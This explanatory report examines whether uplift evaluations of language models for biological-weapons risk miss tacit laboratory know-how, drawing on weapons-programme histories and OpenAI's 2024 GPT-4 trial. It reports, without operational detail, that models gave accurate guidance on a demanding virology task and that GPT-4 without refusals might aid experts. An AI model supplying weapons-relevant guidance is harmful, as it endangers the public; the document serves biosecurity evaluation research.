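# Do uplift evaluations of language models miss the tacit expertise that weapons require?

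## Uplift, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge

An uplift evaluation measures how much a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) adds to what a person could already do towards a dangerous goal. Most of the debate concerns biological weapons. Governments and AI developers use these evaluations when deciding how to handle a new model. Most published evaluations score written work, such as a plan, an answer to a technical question, or a diagnosis of a failed experiment.

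Leading models outscore experts, including virologists, on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 5.2% of novices with access to the leading models of the time completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet. Critics of written tests argue that the hard part of biology is know-how that people acquire by doing it, and that written answers cannot reveal it. Others reply that beginners pick up the basic skills quickly and that models can put much of the rest into words.

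### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance when a model is added to the resources they already have. If someone writes a good plan with a chatbot but would have written an equally good one with a search engine, the uplift is zero. Researchers measure uplift with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running such studies, points out that "uplift" is a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

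*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". In a paper from RAND, an American research institute, it means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved the term for helping bad actors cause real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's scores from one version to the next, which does not measure human performance. Two documents that report "uplift" may therefore be referring to different things.

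Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 would succeed at a task without a model and 10 in 100,000 would succeed with one. The risk ratio (the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it) is 10, and the difference between the two rates is 9 in 100,000, or 0.009 percentage points. The same result sounds far worse as "ten times more likely" than as "9 more successes per 100,000 attempts". If a model instead raises success at an easier task from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 percentage points. The expected number of extra successes is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try. Even a tiny difference can matter if each success would do enormous harm.

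Rare successes are also hard to study. With 75 people in each arm of a trial and the rates from the first example, the expected number of successes is below 0.01 in either arm, so almost every such trial would record no successes in either arm, whatever the ratio. Uplift is also hard to measure on very easy tasks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note that if most people in the control group finish the task, the trial has no room left to show a gain. These problems are one reason to follow the advice in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and report the effect in its original units with a confidence interval. A report of "no significant difference" alone may mean that there was little uplift or that the trial could not have detected it.

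### Knowledge that does not travel by text

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and that a reader can use from the text alone. A railway timetable is a pure case. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is unwritten, or that text alone cannot pass on. Most cyclists, for example, cannot say how they stay upright. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell." *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes this remark in its critique of fears about bioterrorism.

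In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and the division matters a good deal for what a chatbot could teach.

Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. For example, a baker might forget to say in her recipe that her oven runs hot, though she could explain this in one sentence. Much of what the laser builders had to learn in person was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle or feel when dough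 is ready. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group and its standards. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable.

Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no foreseeable way to do the same for collective knowledge. For example, riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, and a physicist can describe how a bicycle stays up, and an engineer can build a machine that rides one. The description still won't keep a beginner from falling off. Uplift depends on whether a reader can act on written knowledge, which is a separate question from whether somebody can write it down.

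Writers on biological weapons mostly use a variant of Collins's scheme. Revill and Jefferson distinguish weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that people could write down but usually don't, or that is hard to find; it corresponds closely to Collins's relational kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of hand and eye acquired by practice, as in Collins. Communal tacit knowledge is know-how that a working group holds collectively and in its routines. It matches Collins's scheme least closely, because he means the standards of a whole society or craft, while Revill and Jefferson mean what experts from several disciplines develop by working together.

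Researchers disagree about how far communal knowledge is a distinct kind of knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of what its members know and tends to disappear when the team separates. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak allow that practices a group worked out together can still be weak or somatic knowledge. If so, a team could write some of these practices down.

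One ordinary laboratory task, moving small, measured volumes of liquid with a hand-held tool called a pipette, can involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once. Olvera observes in *Tacit Knowledge* that a protocol may say "pipette gently" when how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument. Some of this is weak tacit knowledge, which a colleague could explain. Knowing how hard to press with the thumb is somatic, and a laboratory's habits about who checks what are communal. Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. So when a beginner's experiment fails, often neither the beginner nor a researcher who records only the failure can tell what knowledge was missing.

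Tacit knowledge is not always hard to acquire. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before a pipetting task works, but a reader with laboratory experience objected in a comment on her essay that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions. According to Jia and colleagues, manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose failures that no document covers takes years. These are practitioners' estimates rather than measurements, but they show that the phrase "the tacit knowledge barrier" groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

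### A two-factor model

A simple model makes the dispute easier to state. To succeed, a person needs a plan that would work and must then carry it out:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{correct plan}) \times P(\text{execution} \mid \text{correct plan})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that somebody with a correct plan executes it. The model assumes that nobody succeeds with a wrong plan. Its separation of planning from execution resembles the distinction that Romero-Severson and colleagues draw between knowledge-based uplift and what they call "real" uplift, a rise in practical ability in a laboratory.

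In a hypothetical written-answer trial, a language model raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 80%. The table uses invented numbers to show four situations that would all produce this result.

| Situation | Execution, without → with model | Success, without → with model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution is fairly easy; the model doesn't affect it | 50% → 50% | 10% → 40% | 4 | 30 points |
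| Execution is hard; the model doesn't affect it | 2% → 2% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 4 | 1.2 points |
| Execution is hard; the model helps with it | 2% → 10% | 0.4% → 8% | 20 | 7.6 points |
| Execution is hard; the model misleads people during it | 2% → 0.5% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 1 | 0 points |

The critics' case, in its simplest form, is that a gain of 60 points on paper shrinks to 1.2 points in the laboratory when execution is hard and the model doesn't affect it. Success is still four times as likely, however. If execution stays the same, a written test can therefore give a fair estimate of the ratio between success rates while greatly overstating the difference between them.

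The bottom two rows do not rely on that assumption. A model might improve execution by helping somebody interpret a failed attempt. It might also make execution worse if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, people without enough background cannot tell when AI-generated guidance is wrong. The same written score is then compatible with a twentyfold increase or no increase.

Small improvements in how well someone executes each step can also greatly raise their chance of completing a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is about 3%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%, nearly four times as high.

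Critics also question how much a model can improve the plan itself. Olvera stresses that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades. If 80% of people could already find a correct plan without a model, even a perfect planning assistant could multiply the success rate by at most 1.25 unless it also improved execution. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a correct plan. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, people must adapt a protocol to local equipment, materials and expertise. If so, finding a document is only part of having a plan, and people revise the plan as they work, which makes planning and execution harder to separate in a real laboratory than in the formula.

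### What a written test measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and applies it to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. A benchmark score is useful only as an estimate of some capability beyond the benchmark.

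Evaluations outside biology also have this weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Two parts of construct validity bear on uplift. Content validity is how well a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure, and a written test of laboratory ability leaves some out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a version of this fault that fits the critics' complaint, in which a trial scores only the part of performance that the model makes easier. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later performance. A test with poor content validity can still predict well. For example,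 a written exam in music theory probably predicts playing ability to some extent among conservatory students, because years of training improve both.

A language model may break that correlation. A beginner who is given perfect answers to a music theory exam still cannot play an instrument. A written test that sorts trained biologists quite well could therefore be a poor guide to the ability of a novice who got the same answers from a chatbot. A benchmark is a weaker guide still, because the model answers the questions alone. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks do not show whether novices can draw expert-level answers out of a model or apply them over a long task. A trial that scores people's written answers does test whether they can get useful material from the model, but not whether they can use it in the laboratory.

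### Three claims that the debate runs together

The claim that uplift evaluations miss tacit knowledge can mean that the tests omit it, that it is the main barrier to making a weapon, or that models cannot supply it. People often assert all three together, but each needs its own evidence.

Readers can check the claim that tests omit tacit knowledge by looking at the questions. The claim is strongest for somatic skill, which no written answer can display. It is harder to defend for weak tacit knowledge, because question writers can interview experts and ask about things they never publish. Olvera names SecureBio's virology evaluation as one of the few attempts to go well beyond textbooks, but leaves open whether it captures enough to predict performance.

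A language model's score cannot settle whether tacit knowledge is the main barrier to weapons work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the record of past programmes that it is, though she also counts integration and organisation among the obstacles. Jia and colleagues answer that what matters is which skills a harmful outcome requires, and that some of those skills may not need expert judgment. Both sides cite iGEM, a competition in which some 7,500 students a year engineer biological systems. Jia and colleagues take it as a sign that novices learn laboratory skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues had pointed out years earlier that senior faculty guide iGEM teams closely, and they cite a student who gave up laboratory work because there was too little time to learn the basics. Both observations can be true, but neither shows how fast a novice learns without a supervisor, which is the case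 that matters here.

The claim that models cannot supply tacit knowledge depends heavily on how the term is defined. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions, even correct ones, are only explicit data and confer no skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises the opposite argument, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, that tacit knowledge can be broken into separate capabilities and that models may be able to put guidance for each into words. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody expresses it, so it is trivially true that no text supplies tacit knowledge, but the amount of knowledge that is tacit may shrink as models improve. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, had already criticised policy papers for redefining the term as something that the internet could transfer.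 Distinguishing between kinds of tacit knowledge resolves part of the disagreement. A model can supply weak tacit knowledge if it has the relevant facts. For somatic skill, it can at most make practice more efficient, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

The direction and size of a written test's error also depend on the answer to this last question. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier and models cannot help with it, a large gain on a written test overstates the change in what people can do. If it is the main barrier and models do help with it, a test that covers only plans can understate the change, as in the table's twentyfold case. If tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier, leaving it out of the test causes little error.

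## What the history of weapons programmes shows about tacit knowledge

The claim that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a weapon rests largely on histories of past programmes. Researchers have interviewed scientists from these programmes and asked why well-funded teams took so long or fell short. The argument was developed in a study of nuclear weapons, and much of it reappears in later work on biological weapons.

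### Nuclear weapons design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines*) investigated whether people could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If written documents were enough, the ability would be permanent, because so much of the relevant physics and engineering is public. If designers also need skills that pass only from person to person, a pause of about two generations could end it, and people would have to reinvent the weapon even if they had the documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the wartime history of the Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and the records of countries that acquired the bomb later.

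When Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists already understood the idea of the bomb quite well. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest of the work would be easy once the material was available. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Tasks that the physicists had thought simple turned out to need specialists from other fields, including an entomologist hired for skill in handling tiny samples.

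Not all of this growth is evidence of tacit knowledge. Part of it came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, and much of the work was on problems nobody had solved yet, so explicit knowledge was missing too. But the episode does show that experts can badly misjudge the work needed to turn a sound idea into a working device. Graders who rate the feasibility of written plans in an uplift trial make the same kind of judgement.

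By the 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had decades of test results, the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines. Yet they told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that they still depended on judgement, meaning a feel for what would work and for when to distrust a simulation. A new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and couldn't do it. But the designers had a stake in the matter, because limits on nuclear testing were a live political issue, and the more their work depended on judgement that only tests could check, the stronger their case for continuing to test.

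MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even the Soviet and British nuclear programmes, which set out to copy an American design, ended up reinventing much of it. They are responding to apparent evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge: by the mid-1990s, five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, despite efforts to keep weapons scientists from moving between programmes. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), a paper in the CIA's journal, the Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but needed four years, slightly longer than the American wartime project had taken. It also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

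A cleaner comparison comes from within the United States. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. But as Dennis notes, the designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques, which would have made early failures more likely for anyone.

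Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme. He expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and delays. This is a weaker claim than many people mean when they call tacit knowledge a barrier, though delay can matter a great deal if a group runs out of money or the police find it before it succeeds.

MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They accept that some know-how carries over from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and they could not rule out a simpler route to a crude but workable weapon. Of these caveats, the last matters most for bioterrorism, because a small group may settle for a much cruder weapon than a state would.

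At least one weapons complex has lost some of its know-how. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes the case, and a blogger with laboratory experience retells it in a *Book review*. In the late 1990s, the US Department of Energy found that it could no longer make a foam it needed for warheads. The people who had made it were long retired, and their documentation was inadequate. Developing a substitute took nine years and $70 million. Better record-keeping might have prevented some of this, so at least part of the lost knowledge may have been weak tacit knowledge.

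### Biological weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book is the fullest case for a similar barrier in biology. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012, and drew on newly declassified records. The table gives her figures for the five programmes she examined and her classification of their staff. She defines a novice as someone with a general education in the discipline but no specific or practical expertise, and a sub-expert as a trained specialist with no experience of weapons work.

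| Programme | Staff | Duration and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Experts | About 60 years, $35 billion | Several traditional agents in weapons; work on engineered agents stayed exploratory |
| United States | Experts | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that largely failed to meet military requirements |
| Iraq | Mostly sub-experts | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
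| South Africa | Mostly sub-experts | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Novices | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Programmes with less expertise got worse results, as we would expect if tacit knowledge were a barrier. But they also spent less and ran for less time, so the pattern can't show which of these factors mattered. The superpowers' results were failures only relative to their budgets and to what their militaries wanted.

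In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) attributes the poor results to what she calls intangible factors, including how a programme divides its work, how managers run it and whether its scientists can talk to each other. She argues that the same factors held back the programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, and that secrecy makes all these factors worse.

The Soviet programme illustrates the argument best. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of the book, summarises what the scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The scientists had little contact with other researchers, sometimes even within their own laboratories, and KGB officers reported on their progress. Some felt pressure to falsify results, and others followed orders they knew would lead to failure. In a few cases the government let scientists communicate more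 openly, and their results improved. The scientists were presumably much the same before and after, so this is fairly good evidence that organisation mattered. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the government relaxed the rules where it particularly wanted progress and may have given those projects more attention in other ways.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a more specific example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon from these, and they filled the gaps only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Production took five years to achieve. After the gaps were filled, adapting the process to the plant and its surroundings took three additional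 years of testing, and the final product differed from the original.

The Stepnogorsk case is the best evidence in this literature that documents alone may not be enough even for trained staff, because visitors had to supply the missing knowledge. The visitors knew things that the documents left out, but even they did not know in advance how the process would behave at the new site, so the staff had to find out by experiment. Advice that only passed on the visitors' know-how would have filled the gaps in the documents but not resolved the uncertainty about the new site, whereas advice that helped people interpret failed experiments might have reduced the time spent on both problems.

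The American programme fits a claim about tacit knowledge less well. Nolan reports that after an overly secretive start, its scientists mixed freely with each other and outside academics, which is how tacit knowledge is supposed to spread. They produced a good deal of useful science, including dozens of vaccines. According to the *Book review*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the disappointing military results on poor cooperation between scientists and the armed forces, early upheavals in the programme's facilities and the dozen or so agencies that shared control. A programme with plenty of know-how can fail for these reasons, so counting its failure as evidence of a tacit barrier stretches the term to cover almost anything that can go wrong in a large organisation.

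Aum Shinrikyo most resembles the kind of group that uplift evaluations are about. It had money and several years, and its members had some scientific education but no practical expertise. It was also badly run. According to the book, its leaders chose people for loyalty over competence and set goals that their scientists could not meet. They punished failure, which led staff to report false results. The threat of police attention also interrupted the work. Lack of skill alone may have been enough to make the programme fail, but the case cannot show this, because no comparable group had equally inexperienced members and better management.

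Kathleen Vogel has studied how social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics have shaped American threat assessments since the 1990s. Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, which announces a talk on her book of the same name, lists her cases as Soviet anthrax weapons, the supposed Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. Angeli Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk by Vogel reports her complaint that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. This gives a reason to expect that assessments overstate threats, but it doesn't show how much tacit knowledge any particular weapon requires.

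Vogel's earlier paper, *Bioweapons proliferation*, argues that existing accounts of tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing threats or designing policies. *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) argues that ignoring tacit knowledge distorts people's view of the threat, but also that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier it creates. On this account, the barrier is real but changes over time, so a finding about a programme in the 1970s may not hold for one today.

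### The dispute over de-skilling

"De-skilling" is the idea that new technology lets people with less training do what used to take an expert. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted this of one innovation after another since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she argues that these predictions look at only one part of the job.

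She says most assessments concern the first stage, designing or obtaining a biological agent. A weapons programme has several further stages, each of which needs different skills, and problems at one can ruin the earlier work. Somebody must also coordinate the stages and keep people, supplies and working routines in place for years. Covert programmes tend to do this badly, because most start with little relevant expertise and the need to avoid detection leads them to manage work in ways that make learning harder. The article uses the same historical material as her book, so it extends her argument without adding independent evidence.

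A simplified calculation shows what her point about stages does to an estimate of uplift. Suppose a programme has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3.1\%$$

If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.5^4 \approx 5.6\%$$

A gain of 40 percentage points at one stage raises the overall chance of success by 2.5 points, although the programme is still 1.8 times as likely to succeed. With only two stages, the same help would raise the overall chance from 25% to 45%. The benefit therefore depends a good deal on how many difficult stages a group has to get through, and a state that wants a military arsenal may face more of them than a group with smaller aims.

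Technology has made individual techniques easier. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, and users now need only some training to use them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that new tools simplify particular tasks, but argues in her book that they seldom automate a whole task and that users need expertise to deal with the new problems the tools bring.

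Her book says that expertise will remain an important barrier unless future technologies make biological materials behave predictably. The *Book review* treats this condition as the central issue, because synthetic biologists are trying to make biology predictable. The reviewer found the historical argument convincing but doubted that the barrier would last.

If earlier warnings about de-skilling were exaggerated, that is a reason to doubt the next one. It is a fairly weak reason when it comes to language models, however, because most of the earlier innovations were tools for particular tasks, whereas a person can describe a failed attempt to a model and ask what went wrong. That is closer to the help the Stepnogorsk staff got from their visitors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself wants more evidence of this practical kind, and recommends observing scientists who use AI tools in their experiments,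 including the problems they run into.

### The case that the barrier is only assumed

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the reassurance that people draw from these histories. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb. He carried out complex chemical syntheses alone, with no formal training in chemistry, which is a counterexample to the claim that difficult technical work always requires an apprenticeship. They also discuss past efforts to document procedures for producing viruses, which suggest that people can write down more of the relevant knowledge than the sociologists imply. From these examples they derive the elements of success that they think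 models can put into words.

They then tested this in conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, and conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They want developers to build better benchmarks around the elements of success, but doubt that benchmarks alone will prevent a catastrophe.

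The Norwegian case refutes the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, that nobody can learn complex and dangerous technical work without a teacher. It is very little evidence of how often people succeed without one. One success might have come from ten serious attempts or from a thousand, and attempts that don't lead to an attack usually attract less attention than those that do. Explosives may also be a poor guide to biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms evolve and are sensitive to handling and surroundings, so a procedure that worked once may not work again. But much of the best evidence for her side of the debate comes from nuclear weapons, whose materials are also far more predictable than living things.

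The conversations with the models are evidence of what they can write but, like a benchmark score, don't show what a novice could do with the answers. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but that strengthens only the finding about written guidance.

Brent and McKelvey's claim that the tacit-knowledge barrier is assumed rather than shown seems too strong for state programmes. The Stepnogorsk case and the interviews with nuclear designers are evidence that trained people with good documents still lacked something important. The claim is more plausible for a small group with modest aims, because Aum Shinrikyo is the only such group among the five programmes, and it had so many other problems that its failure is hard to interpret.

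### How long the skills take to learn

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that a barrier exists but think people are wrong about where it lies. They rank skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days or weeks. Running a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does recognising common failures that have documented fixes. Adapting a procedure to different equipment or local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They call expert judgement, which is among the slowest skills to acquire, a legitimate barrier for novices.

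Jia and colleagues argue that treating all of these skills as one barrier makes the easy ones look as difficult as the hard ones. Basic competence is common. American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and amateurs work in community laboratories or build their own. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

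The number of graduates, like the iGEM figures, is weak evidence of how quickly somebody learns without a supervisor. The *Book review* describes how the reviewer, as a college student, tried to grow cells in culture, a routine laboratory technique. The reviewer had equipment, the internet, a professor and weekly help from a student who did this work professionally. After five months the project had basically stalled, and nobody could work out why. One anecdote can't overturn the estimate of weeks or months, but it suggests that a technique that is routine for experienced people can take a beginner much longer than that.

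The historical cases and SecureBio's ranking conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The staff at Stepnogorsk presumably knew how to handle basic equipment, but they took years to adapt a process to a new site, a task that Jia and colleagues also place near the slow end of the ranking. Nobody in this exchange claims that adapting a complex process is quick, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main examples do not depend on simple manual skills being hard to learn.

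The main disagreement is about which skills a harmful act requires. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, the difficulties of the Soviet programme are mostly irrelevant to the threat from small groups. Otherwise, a person who has learned the basics still can't carry out the act, so it matters little how easy the basics are to learn. Outsiders have little means of checking the claim because publishing detailed evidence for it would be hazardous.

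Jia and colleagues' point about numbers also affects whom an uplift evaluation should study. If hundreds of thousands of people already have basic laboratory skills, a trial that recruits only complete beginners leaves out a large group. These people lack help with adaptation and diagnosis. A written test can cover more of adaptation and diagnosis than of manual skill, so its omissions might matter less for them than for beginners.

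### From a handful of programmes to the next attempt

Even a perfect record of failure would say little if it contained only a few cases. Suppose five groups try independently, each with the same chance of success, *p*, and all five fail. The probability of that result is

$$(1-p)^5$$

Five failures in five attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%, because at any lower rate the chance of five failures in a row is above the usual 5% threshold. The five actual programmes are a worse sample than five similar attempts would be, because they differed enormously in their aims and resources.

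Researchers can also study only the programmes they know about. The huge Soviet programme had run for decades before officials acknowledged it in 1992. Small groups that gave up early may have left no trace, and the same is true of any group that succeeded but never used its weapon. Missing failures and missing successes bias the record in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the known cases make success look too rare or too common.

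The *Book review* notes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's five cases leave out Japan's military programme before and during the Second World War, which attacked Chinese cities and killed many people. The reviewer suggests that the programme benefited from government support, stable leadership, a main site and constant testing, with little concern for secrecy. These are largely the conditions under which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect a programme to do well, so the case fits her theory about organisation. But it undermines the impression that biological weapons programmes nearly always fail.

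All of these programmes also began before anyone could consult a language model. Their scientists had to get missing know-how from other people or by trial and error, and secrecy made it hard to ask outsiders. If a model can answer some of the questions that a covert group could not safely ask an expert, secrecy would hinder the group less. A model would help much less with loyal but incompetent staff, leaders who punish bad news or a process that behaves differently in a new building, and we cannot tell from the historical record how much difference it would make overall.

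## The GPT-4 trial of January 2024

A randomised trial can isolate what a language model adds to a person's abilities, at least for written tasks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of this kind using GPT-4, the company's most powerful model at the time. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. But people still disagree about how to interpret small trials, and most of those disagreements came up in the argument over this one.

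OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model could give people more access to information about biological threats than the internet already did. A warning would be a reason for caution and further testing, but it would not by itself show that the model was dangerous.

### Design and scoring

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly divided each cohort into two groups of 25. One group could use the internet and their own knowledge, and the other could also use GPT-4. Participants in the internet-only group could be disqualified for using a chatbot or a search engine's AI features.

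OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants worked alone on one written task for each stage. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, wrote the tasks. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that participants never had to make the stages fit together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts among the main difficulties of a real programme.

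Sessions lasted up to five hours. The median participant needed about three, and only 2 of the 100 ran out of time.

A virologist from Gryphon scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, using a detailed rubric for each task. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI used a language model as a third check. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4. This grading was better than in many studies, but confirming existing scores is a weaker check than scoring the answers independently.

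Accuracy measured whether an answer contained the key steps, and a score of 10 meant the person had completed the task. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task. For example, if one part has five steps worth a point each, somebody who misses only the second step receives one point. A chatbot that supplies that step raises the score by four points, while supplying the fifth step to somebody who already had the first four raises it by only one.

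This rule is reasonable because failure at an early step would also stop a real attempt. Walsh (2024) objects in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the rule gives similar scores to a person who makes one early mistake and a person who knows nothing. The rule probably also makes the scores more erratic, which makes a real gain harder to detect.

### Results

The table shows the average difference between people with GPT-4 and people with only the internet.

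| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (out of 10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (out of 10) | No trend | No trend |
| Time taken | No saving | No saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The null results in the last three rows are fairly uninformative. Innovation scores were low in every group, which OpenAI suggests may be because well-known methods were enough. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes each on average, with or without GPT-4, but the experts had little reason to hurry if, as Walsh reports, OpenAI paid them $100 an hour.

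OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", a gain too small to be conclusive. Anders (2024) presented this as good news, "sort of", in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. But OpenAI also said that GPT-4 without its usual refusals may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, even though none of the differences was statistically significant.

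### The Bonferroni correction

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the scatter in individual scores and can detect only a gap in the expected direction. It ran one test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50.

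The trouble with running many tests is that some will look significant by luck. If a model has no effect at all and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among *k* tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

The chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 tests, according to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*, and 92% for 50. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by making each test stricter. *Etymologia* (2015), a short article on the term, explains that researchers divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, so five comparisons at an overall level of 5% need a level of 1% each. The article also mentions the usual criticism that the method is too conservative when there are many tests and makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 tests at once, each one had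 to meet a significance level of 0.1%.

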